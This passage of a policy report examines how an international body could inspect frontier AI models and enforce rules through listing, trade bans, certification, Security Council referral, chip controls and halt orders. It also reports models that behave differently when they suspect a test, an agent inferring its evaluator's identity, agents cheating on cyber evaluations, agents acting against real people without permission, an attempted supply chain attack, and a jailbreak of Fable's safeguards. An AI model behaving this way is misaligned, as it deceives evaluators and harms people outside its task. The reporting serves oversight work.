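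Another government could easily interrupt this, as Britain found out in September 2026. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first and had the same policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

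AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The US government soon changed its mind. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he said a recent summit with King Charles III had made the conversations possible. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

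*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) describes the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance. It also reports that Trump's new AI task force had just said developers must report security incidents involving their models. If binding, this requirement would fill part of the gap in federal incident reporting.

The American request had a reasonable motive. A model that is good at finding security flaws may find them in American systems, and whoever tests it first may learn about them first. But that concern would be even stronger with an international body that had Chinese or Russian staff than with a British agency. A request was enough to delay access for AISI, which belongs to one of America's closest allies and is the best-funded government body of its kind. A treaty would at least need to set how long a government may keep a model from the international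 testers.

Other countries can't simply rely on American test results. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in August that the US government had not published its framework for testing models' cyber abilities, and that the benchmark was classified. Publishing the test might help attackers, but a foreign government that can't see it can't judge whether a pass is meaningful or whether the testers treat every company alike.

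### What METR saw and what it could publish

An outsider with deep access can learn things that are not public. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it considers that figure very uncertain.

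Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, but METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's own index because its access let it include newer, unreleased models. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider could not have established this from the public report alone.

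But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledges that readers must trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defends them in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument, because spreading the methods would worsen the problem METR was measuring.

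METR had an easier time in the spring, when it assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it explicitly notes. Voluntary access may therefore work well until an evaluator finds something that a company has a strong reason to keep secret.

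Verification can work even if the public doesn't see the evidence. The IAEA keeps plant designs and many of its inspectors' measurements confidential, but it reports to a board of governments, and the inspected state can't delete evidence from that report. METR saw Anthropic's data, but no government was entitled to receive the unredacted findings. An international AI body could publish a short conclusion and give the full evidence to a small group of member states, if its founding treaty provided for this.

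Anthropic offered somewhat better terms in another arrangement, announced on 15 October while METR was still working on the assessment that Anthropic later redacted. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that redactions are limited to areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. McCandlish described this plan for embedded evaluators as separate from the assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Agreeing on the grounds for redaction in advance is a good idea that a treaty could copy.

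It is still an arrangement between a company and a nonprofit. METR accepts donations but no payment for its assessments, which protects it from the conflict of interest that corrupted Enron's auditors. But it would have trouble doing its job without the access and free model usage that AI companies provide.

### Models that suspect a test

Even with complete access to a model, evaluators may not get a useful result, because the model may behave differently during a test. This matters most for alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as it should when it has an opportunity not to. If a model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested, a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Monitoring the model in use may not solve this problem. Developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, but AISI's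 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

A model can suspect a test without being able to recognise one, though, and a model that suspected a test everywhere might behave equally well everywhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., April 2026) describes a test set-up whose records none of the models tried could reliably tell apart from those of real use, but still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. The same month, AISI reported that an open-source agent inside one of its test environments had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

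Car regulators have had a similar problem. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had found the first signs by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to check records of what models do for real users. That would require more access than a few weeks with a copy of the model, and rules to protect the privacy of the people in those records.

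Testers also need enough skill to notice when a result is misleading. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a post in July. It has also found that an agent's measured ability changes with how much computing power it is allowed to use during the test. Two honest institutes could therefore rate the same model differently, and a treaty that relied on a capability threshold would have to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

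### What a legal right of access would change

A coordination-only body could still usefully test models whose developers publish the weights, because anyone can download them. But AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A body that could test only open models would therefore learn about a dangerous ability months after closed models first had it, and even later if companies were using those models internally before release.

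Voluntary access would narrow this gap, but a company could choose when to grant it. If an evaluator published nothing about a company, other governments would not know whether the evaluator had found no problems, the company had refused access, or the company's home government had objected. If the evaluator had a legal right of access, a refusal would be evidence of a possible violation. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation.

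States consent to nuclear inspections in advance by joining a treaty, so inspectors do not have to negotiate each visit. Under an AI treaty, each member state would also have to pass a law requiring its developers to admit inspectors, because companies hold most of the evidence. Without such a law, a government could promise access to a data centre that it had no legal power to open.

The EU has already written a limited right of this kind into law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing it access to evaluate a general-purpose model. But the law covers models on the EU market, so it probably would not apply to a model available to only a few American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was in September.

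A right of access would also make the inspectors a source of risk, because they would hold secrets that spies and competitors want and would run dangerous models themselves. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI in 2026, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission, and the institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack. AISI disclosed the incident and has changed its security. An international body that tested models would need to meet the same containment standard as the companies and let someone else inspect its labs.

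## Enforcement through markets, supply and the Security Council

An inspector who finds a violation can usually do little except report it, and the organisation that receives the report often can't do much more. Most international bodies make a finding and leave governments, banks or companies to decide whether to penalise the violator. An AI body could do the same through any of four channels.

| Channel | Who makes the finding | Who imposes the cost |
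|---|---|---|
| Listing | The Financial Action Task Force | Banks and investors |
| Trade restriction | The Montreal Protocol's member states | The same states, at their borders |
| Certification | A proposed International AI Organization | Its members, through their import and export laws |
| Referral | The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The UN Security Council, and then every UN member |

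### The financial grey list

The Financial Action Task Force keeps two public lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. For countries on its blacklist, such as Iran and North Korea, it calls on other governments to take countermeasures. The grey list is for countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses, and it doesn't formally restrict any transaction. But foreign banks often drop customers in grey-listed countries because checking them is expensive and the banks' own regulators may fine them if they miss something.

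The effect of listing is hard to measure because a badly regulated country might lose investment even if nobody listed it. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, studied mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. They began with 2,842 possible control variables, such as interest rates, growth forecasts and credit ratings in various combinations. They used a statistical technique called lasso to select the ones that best predicted either capital inflows or listing, then estimated the effect of listing with those held constant.

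The study found that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. The estimate ranges from 4.8% when counting the shortest period around the listing to 8.2% when counting the longest. Only 28 of the 81 countries in the main analysis had been on the list, and several earlier studies had found little or no effect.

A newer paper, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It tries to separate the effect of the formal listing from whatever banks had already done during the evaluation, which probably explains part of the gap. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, the newer estimate is $325 million to $650 million a quarter, against $1.9 billion on the earlier one, and even the lower figure is large enough to concern a finance minister.

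Lagarda and Verastegui also found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. A government therefore has a stronger reason to stay off the list than to reform once it is on. They warn that their results concern money moving through formal channels and don't show that listing reduces money laundering.

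The bigger problem for AI is that the losses from listing fell mainly on emerging and developing economies, while the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. Politics can also keep a powerful country off a list. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but put Russia on neither list, although Ukraine had asked it to.

An AI list would also need businesses to enforce it, as banks do. Cloud providers, chip sellers and insurers could refuse to deal with companies in a listed country, but they would have little reason to turn away business unless their own governments penalised them for carelessness. Without such penalties, listing would do little more than embarrass the country.

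### Trade bans under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members may not trade these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The ban on imports from non-members began in 1990 and the ban on exports to them in 1993. Members also agreed to stop importing some products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could be exempted from the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

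A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers for its refrigerators as well as suppliers of CFCs. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992 and is the usual example of a country the trade measures helped persuade. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

It is hard to know how much the bans contributed to this, because chemical companies were also developing substitutes and, from 1991, a fund paid developing countries' extra costs of switching. China joined that year and India the next, after rich countries had agreed to pay. The bans probably worked as well as they did because joining was cheap. Developers of frontier models have no equally good substitute to switch to, so an AI treaty would have to offer something else, perhaps access to computing power or to models that had passed safety tests.

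When Russia admitted that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, the treaty's members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. Production stopped in 2000.

The members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on one measure that would be hard to leave out of an AI treaty. The Protocol called for them to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they concluded that this wasn't feasible. A customs officer can test the coolant in a refrigerator, but a circuit board looks the same whatever the factory cleaned it with. Similarly, a car part designed with an unregulated AI model would look like any other car part.

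### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that meet minimum international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries.

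Trager and colleagues sketch standards that would require governments to license training runs above about 10²⁴ operations, companies that do a lot of training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They expect the compute figure to change over time. It would need to, because it is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

National regulators would inspect their own companies, so an American developer's secrets would stay with American officials. This should make the scheme easier for the leading AI countries to accept than international inspections. But the organisation would be judging each regulator's work largely from outside, and a regulator that wanted to protect a national champion could hide a lot. Countries that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

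In a stronger version, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a violator normally takes political will, and each government would rather let another bear the cost. If the bans are already law, they apply by default, and a government has to act to stop them.

Veldia is a hypothetical mid-sized country with one AI developer, a data centre with 20,000 advanced chips and no law on AI safety. Each year its companies export $10 billion worth of products that use the developer's model, and members of the organisation buy 60% of them.

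The organisation's assessors find that Veldia licenses neither its developer nor its data centre, and refuse certification. The members' import bans then put $6 billion of Veldian sales at risk. Some exporters would find other customers, while others might replace the Veldian model with one trained in a certified country, in which case most of the loss would fall on Veldia's AI developer. Members could prevent this replacement, because Trager and colleagues would let them restrict exports of models, as well as chips, to certified countries. Veldia would also be unable to buy new chips, so its data centre would become more outdated every year.

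Veldia's parliament would very likely pass a licensing law. The law would slow the developer down and a regulator might cost $100 million a year, but staying out would put $6 billion in exports at risk. If members bought only 5% of Veldia's exports, just $500 million would be at risk, and a government facing an angry developer might decide to stay out. The founding members therefore need large markets. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests starting with perhaps just a few major players and letting their trade policies draw in the rest.

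Members then have to enforce the bans. When a Veldian car arrives at a member's port, customs officers face the circuit-board problem, because inspecting the car won't show which AI models were used to design it. They could demand records of every model used, much as forestry schemes track certified wood from the forest to the shop, but a dishonest exporter could leave one out. AI services imported over the internet would be easier to trace to a developer, but they would never pass through a port.

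Veldia might also pass the law but not enforce it. The organisation would have to notice and withdraw the certificate, and by then companies in member countries might depend on Veldian products and lobby against withdrawal. Larger countries would be harder to exclude. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, members would have to give up American models, and most would rather weaken the rules. Trager and colleagues accept that a key market's departure could set off a cascade that reduces the strong version of the scheme to the weaker one or makes it collapse.

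Something close to certification already works in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet the international standards written by ICAO. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's regulator didn't, and until September 2023 Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones. The FAA could impose this restriction without a vote at ICAO. It helped that Mexico needed the American market far more than the United States needed Mexican airlines.

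A trade ban based on another country's laws may also be compatible with trade law. The United States bars shrimp from countries whose rules don't protect sea turtles as well as its own do. The World Trade Organization's judges ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, but they accepted a more flexible version in 2001.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. The finding is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that such enforcement would work for AI, because these treaties are often about trade or finance, which may be easier subjects for treaties.

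### Referral to the Security Council

If the IAEA's board concludes that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, the agency's statute requires it to report the state to the Security Council. The board has 35 member states, none of which has a veto. It can cut off technical help and recommend that the agency's General Conference, where all members vote, suspend the state's membership rights. Both are mild punishments for a government that wants a nuclear weapon. The Security Council can order every country to stop trading with the violator, but Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each block the order.

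Enforcement through the Security Council can be slow, as North Korea's case shows. In April 1993 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the Council for keeping inspectors out of two sites. North Korea had already announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council asked it to reconsider, with China abstaining, and imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for some years. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal. The board reported it again in February, and the Council again imposed no sanctions.

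North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council adopted sanctions five days later, more than 13 years after the first referral. The sanctions became severe only after further tests. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korean exports fell by 86% in 2018, the year after the Council banned most of them, but North Korea kept its weapons. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The sanctions stayed in force, but nobody at the UN was left to report on violations.

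Iran's case moved faster. The board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. American and European measures did much more economic damage than the Council's, especially the restrictions on oil and banking that took effect in 2012. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, so here the pressure did seem to change the government's behaviour, at least until the United States left the deal in 2018.

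The 2015 deal also included a way around the veto. If a party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Like Trager and colleagues' automatic trade bans, the procedure made punishment the default. But governments can still decline to enforce penalties they cannot veto. Russia and China declared the move invalid, and China was the main buyer of Iran's oil.

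A finding can also become a pretext for force. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel had planned the attack long before, and the board had not asked anyone to use force.

Referral to the Security Council would be nearly useless against the United States and China, the countries that matter most for frontier AI, because either could veto action against its own developers. The Council could act against a country like Veldia, provided no permanent member was its patron. The permanent members also lack the common interest that supports the nuclear system. Trager and colleagues point out that they all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but their interests on AI diverge.

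### Chips as leverage

A supplier can sometimes impose a penalty without a vote. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies from certain countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If each chip achieves 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 750 of them could do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the limit is low enough to restrict the training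 of models that reach that threshold.

The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has if it later rents them to a restricted company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier has to ask who the data centre's customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. The US Commerce Department may also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, which is close to what Trager and colleagues wanted members of their proposed organisation to do.

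How much this hurts China depends on how much computing power it has, which nobody outside China knows. Analysts count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April, estimated about 2.8 million by two separate methods but claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, now puts the total at 4.6 million and expects 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of that on American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

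ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented computing makes up roughly a fifth of China's supply, but a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models. Large clusters of chips are scarce inside China. One of Huawei's biggest sites, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world.

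The rule already seems to be having an effect. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, reports that the next model from the Chinese developer Zhipu may slip into 2027, and that Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. Tencent's president has also told analysts to expect slower training, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

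But withholding chips will probably delay China by months at most. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but China's best models are only about six months behind. Chinese developers make up part of the difference by distilling American models. If American companies slowed down too, there would be less to distil, so withholding chips might work better alongside a general slowdown than as part of a race.

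Chips also get past the controls. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips make up about a fifth of China's supply, Hindustan Times reports. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found companies routing chips through Southeast Asia and hiding the buyers behind layers of shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the new rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote.

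The rule may not survive a legal challenge either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had advised that its export regulations didn't cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

The main defect of the American chip controls as a way to enforce safety rules is that adopting even the strictest containment standard would not bring a Chinese company closer to getting a licence. The Commerce Department will decide applications case by case and has not said what it will consider. For chips to work as leverage in a treaty, suppliers would have to promise to sell them to countries that complied, and intend to keep that promise.

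Rented computing would suit such a treaty better than chips. A buyer keeps a chip for years, however the buyer later behaves, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer in minutes and can see at least roughly how much computing the customer is using. The United States is now restricting rented computing, the form of supply it could most easily make conditional.

Other countries could not easily use chips against the United States either. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make things that American AI companies need, but they depend on American protection. China has more room to retaliate. It announced broad controls on rare earths in October 2025, and within weeks China and the United States agreed to suspend several of their restrictions, including a new American export control.

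### Does exclusion make rivals self-sufficient?

A common objection is that a country cut off from foreign chips will learn to make its own, and then nobody will have any leverage over it. China is trying to do this. Hindustan Times reports that it has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which the United States is willing to sell it, so that Chinese companies will buy domestic chips. Huawei expects to release its next training chip in early 2027, three quarters of a year ahead of schedule, according to ServerNews.

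In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes the related objection that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and privately run models, where nobody can check what they are doing. Gomes is mainly defending open models, but the argument also applies to chips. It supports offering monitored cloud access to countries that accept the rules. It doesn't show that restriction makes the world more dangerous overall, because people who evade the restrictions may have much less computing power.

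The reply to the first objection is that China is a long way from self-sufficiency in AI chips. Huawei's chips need HBM, a kind of fast memory that China can't yet make well. Only a fifth of the HBM3 that the Chinese company CXMT produces is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

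These figures are convincing about the next two or three years, but less so about the 2030s. They also compare China with the American frontier, but for a treaty it matters whether a country has enough chips to train a dangerous model. The number needed keeps falling as algorithms improve, so China could have enough even if it remains far behind Nvidia.

Selling China more chips wouldn't necessarily preserve the leverage either, because the Chinese government wants its own chip industry regardless. Chips probably give the United States the most bargaining power now, while about two-thirds of China's expected computing power still depends on American designs. Huawei's long-term plan for catching up is to stack a chip's logic circuits vertically, and its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030.

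## Power to license or halt an AI system

Withholding chips takes time to work, and no penalty can recall a model once its developer has published it. Some proposals would therefore let an international body step in earlier. Under licensing, a company needs the body's permission before it trains or releases a model, while under a system of halt orders it may go ahead until it is told to stop. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear or officials are slow, because the model then stays on hold under licensing but goes ahead under halt orders.

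At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He told ambassadors that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". That is a good reason to make developers prove that a model is safe, but if nobody has a convincing solution, a regulator that insisted on proof would license no models.

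### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty covering all military and civilian models above a compute threshold. The earlier plans they reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ operations to PauseAI's 10²⁵. Their treaty would leave the threshold to the member states' AI safety institutes, which would also decide how to count operations and revise the threshold as algorithms improve.

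An institute or another public body would test each model above the threshold several times during its development, with access to its inner workings. The institutes could also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure that its development paused. Scholefield and colleagues describe the institutes as having "authority to pause development", but governments would carry out the decision.

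Their wording leaves unclear what an institute should do if it can't tell whether a model's risk is acceptable. The institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which sounds like a licence, but a pause follows only if they determine that it is unacceptable, which is how a halt order works.

Scholefield and colleagues concede that testing models is an immature science. Small changes to a prompt can change a result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. They also cite Luca Righetti, who points out that a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti favours tests that could persuade sceptics, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon.

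Some plans would ban large training runs everywhere except in one international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty. It would ban developing superintelligence, which they define for this purpose as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty would limit compute instead.

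| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ training operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another on the same scale without a special exemption, so every frontier developer would have to stop such training.

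Within 120 days, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, each achieving 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the owner of a smaller group could not easily break the ban. The agreement would also restrict research into training methods that need less computation, because such methods would make ever smaller groups of chips dangerous.

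An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body to a four-year term. The Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and keep a list of approved AI techniques.

Suppose an American company plans a training run of 5 × 10²³ operations. The US government reports it in advance and lets the Technical Body examine the code and data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre check that the code uses only approved techniques, and both countries must approve in writing before training starts. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model. If it finds worrying abilities, it can pause this run, or every run of the same kind, until it considers them safe. But either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so the United States could cancel the pause,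 which makes the halt order much weaker than the licence.

If a government lets a banned run continue, another member can complain. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then require extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, a member with "credible evidence" of a banned project could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that never joined. The member would have to publish its reasons and, except in an emergency, try measures such as sanctions first. The Council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

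Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would deprive the world of beneficial AI, require the United States to give up its lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could misuse the monitoring for authoritarian ends. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the proposal. Their conditions for lifting the ban include researchers building up a record, over several years, of solving the problem of making AI do what people intend. They think this could take decades.

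### When the United States stopped two models

No international body has stopped a frontier model, but the US government stopped two in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic as saying that the government knew about the release in advance and did not object.

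On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called them. The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

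The order came from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

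The evidence for the directive was thin. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

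Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem when it could have fixed it or paused access. An administration official said that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level.

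The order came less than a day after Amazon's call, which left very little time for an independent test. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. After the order, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

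On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. He said the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The same department imposed the halt, judged the remedy and decided when to lift the controls.

A court could have provided an outside check. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis novel and uncertain, because the department's export rules had not traditionally covered cloud services. But the controls ended a week after the customer sued, and lawsuits usually take much longer.

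The German broadcaster DW reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the United States now had a "de-facto licensing regime".

### Working out whether to halt

A halt is worth ordering if it prevents more harm than it causes:

$$p \times r \times L > D$$

Here p is the chance of a disaster without the halt, r is the share of that risk the halt removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and D is the loss caused by the delay.

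Suppose, using invented numbers, that a short halt like the one in June addresses a 1% chance that attackers use the model to do $100 billion of damage, and that losing the model for 18 days costs users and the developer $500 million. If the halt removes all the risk, it prevents $1 billion of damage on average, twice its cost, and is worth ordering. But if attackers can get nearly the same help from other models, the halt might remove only 5% of the risk. It would then prevent $50 million of damage on average, a tenth of its cost. This is why it mattered whether older models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do.

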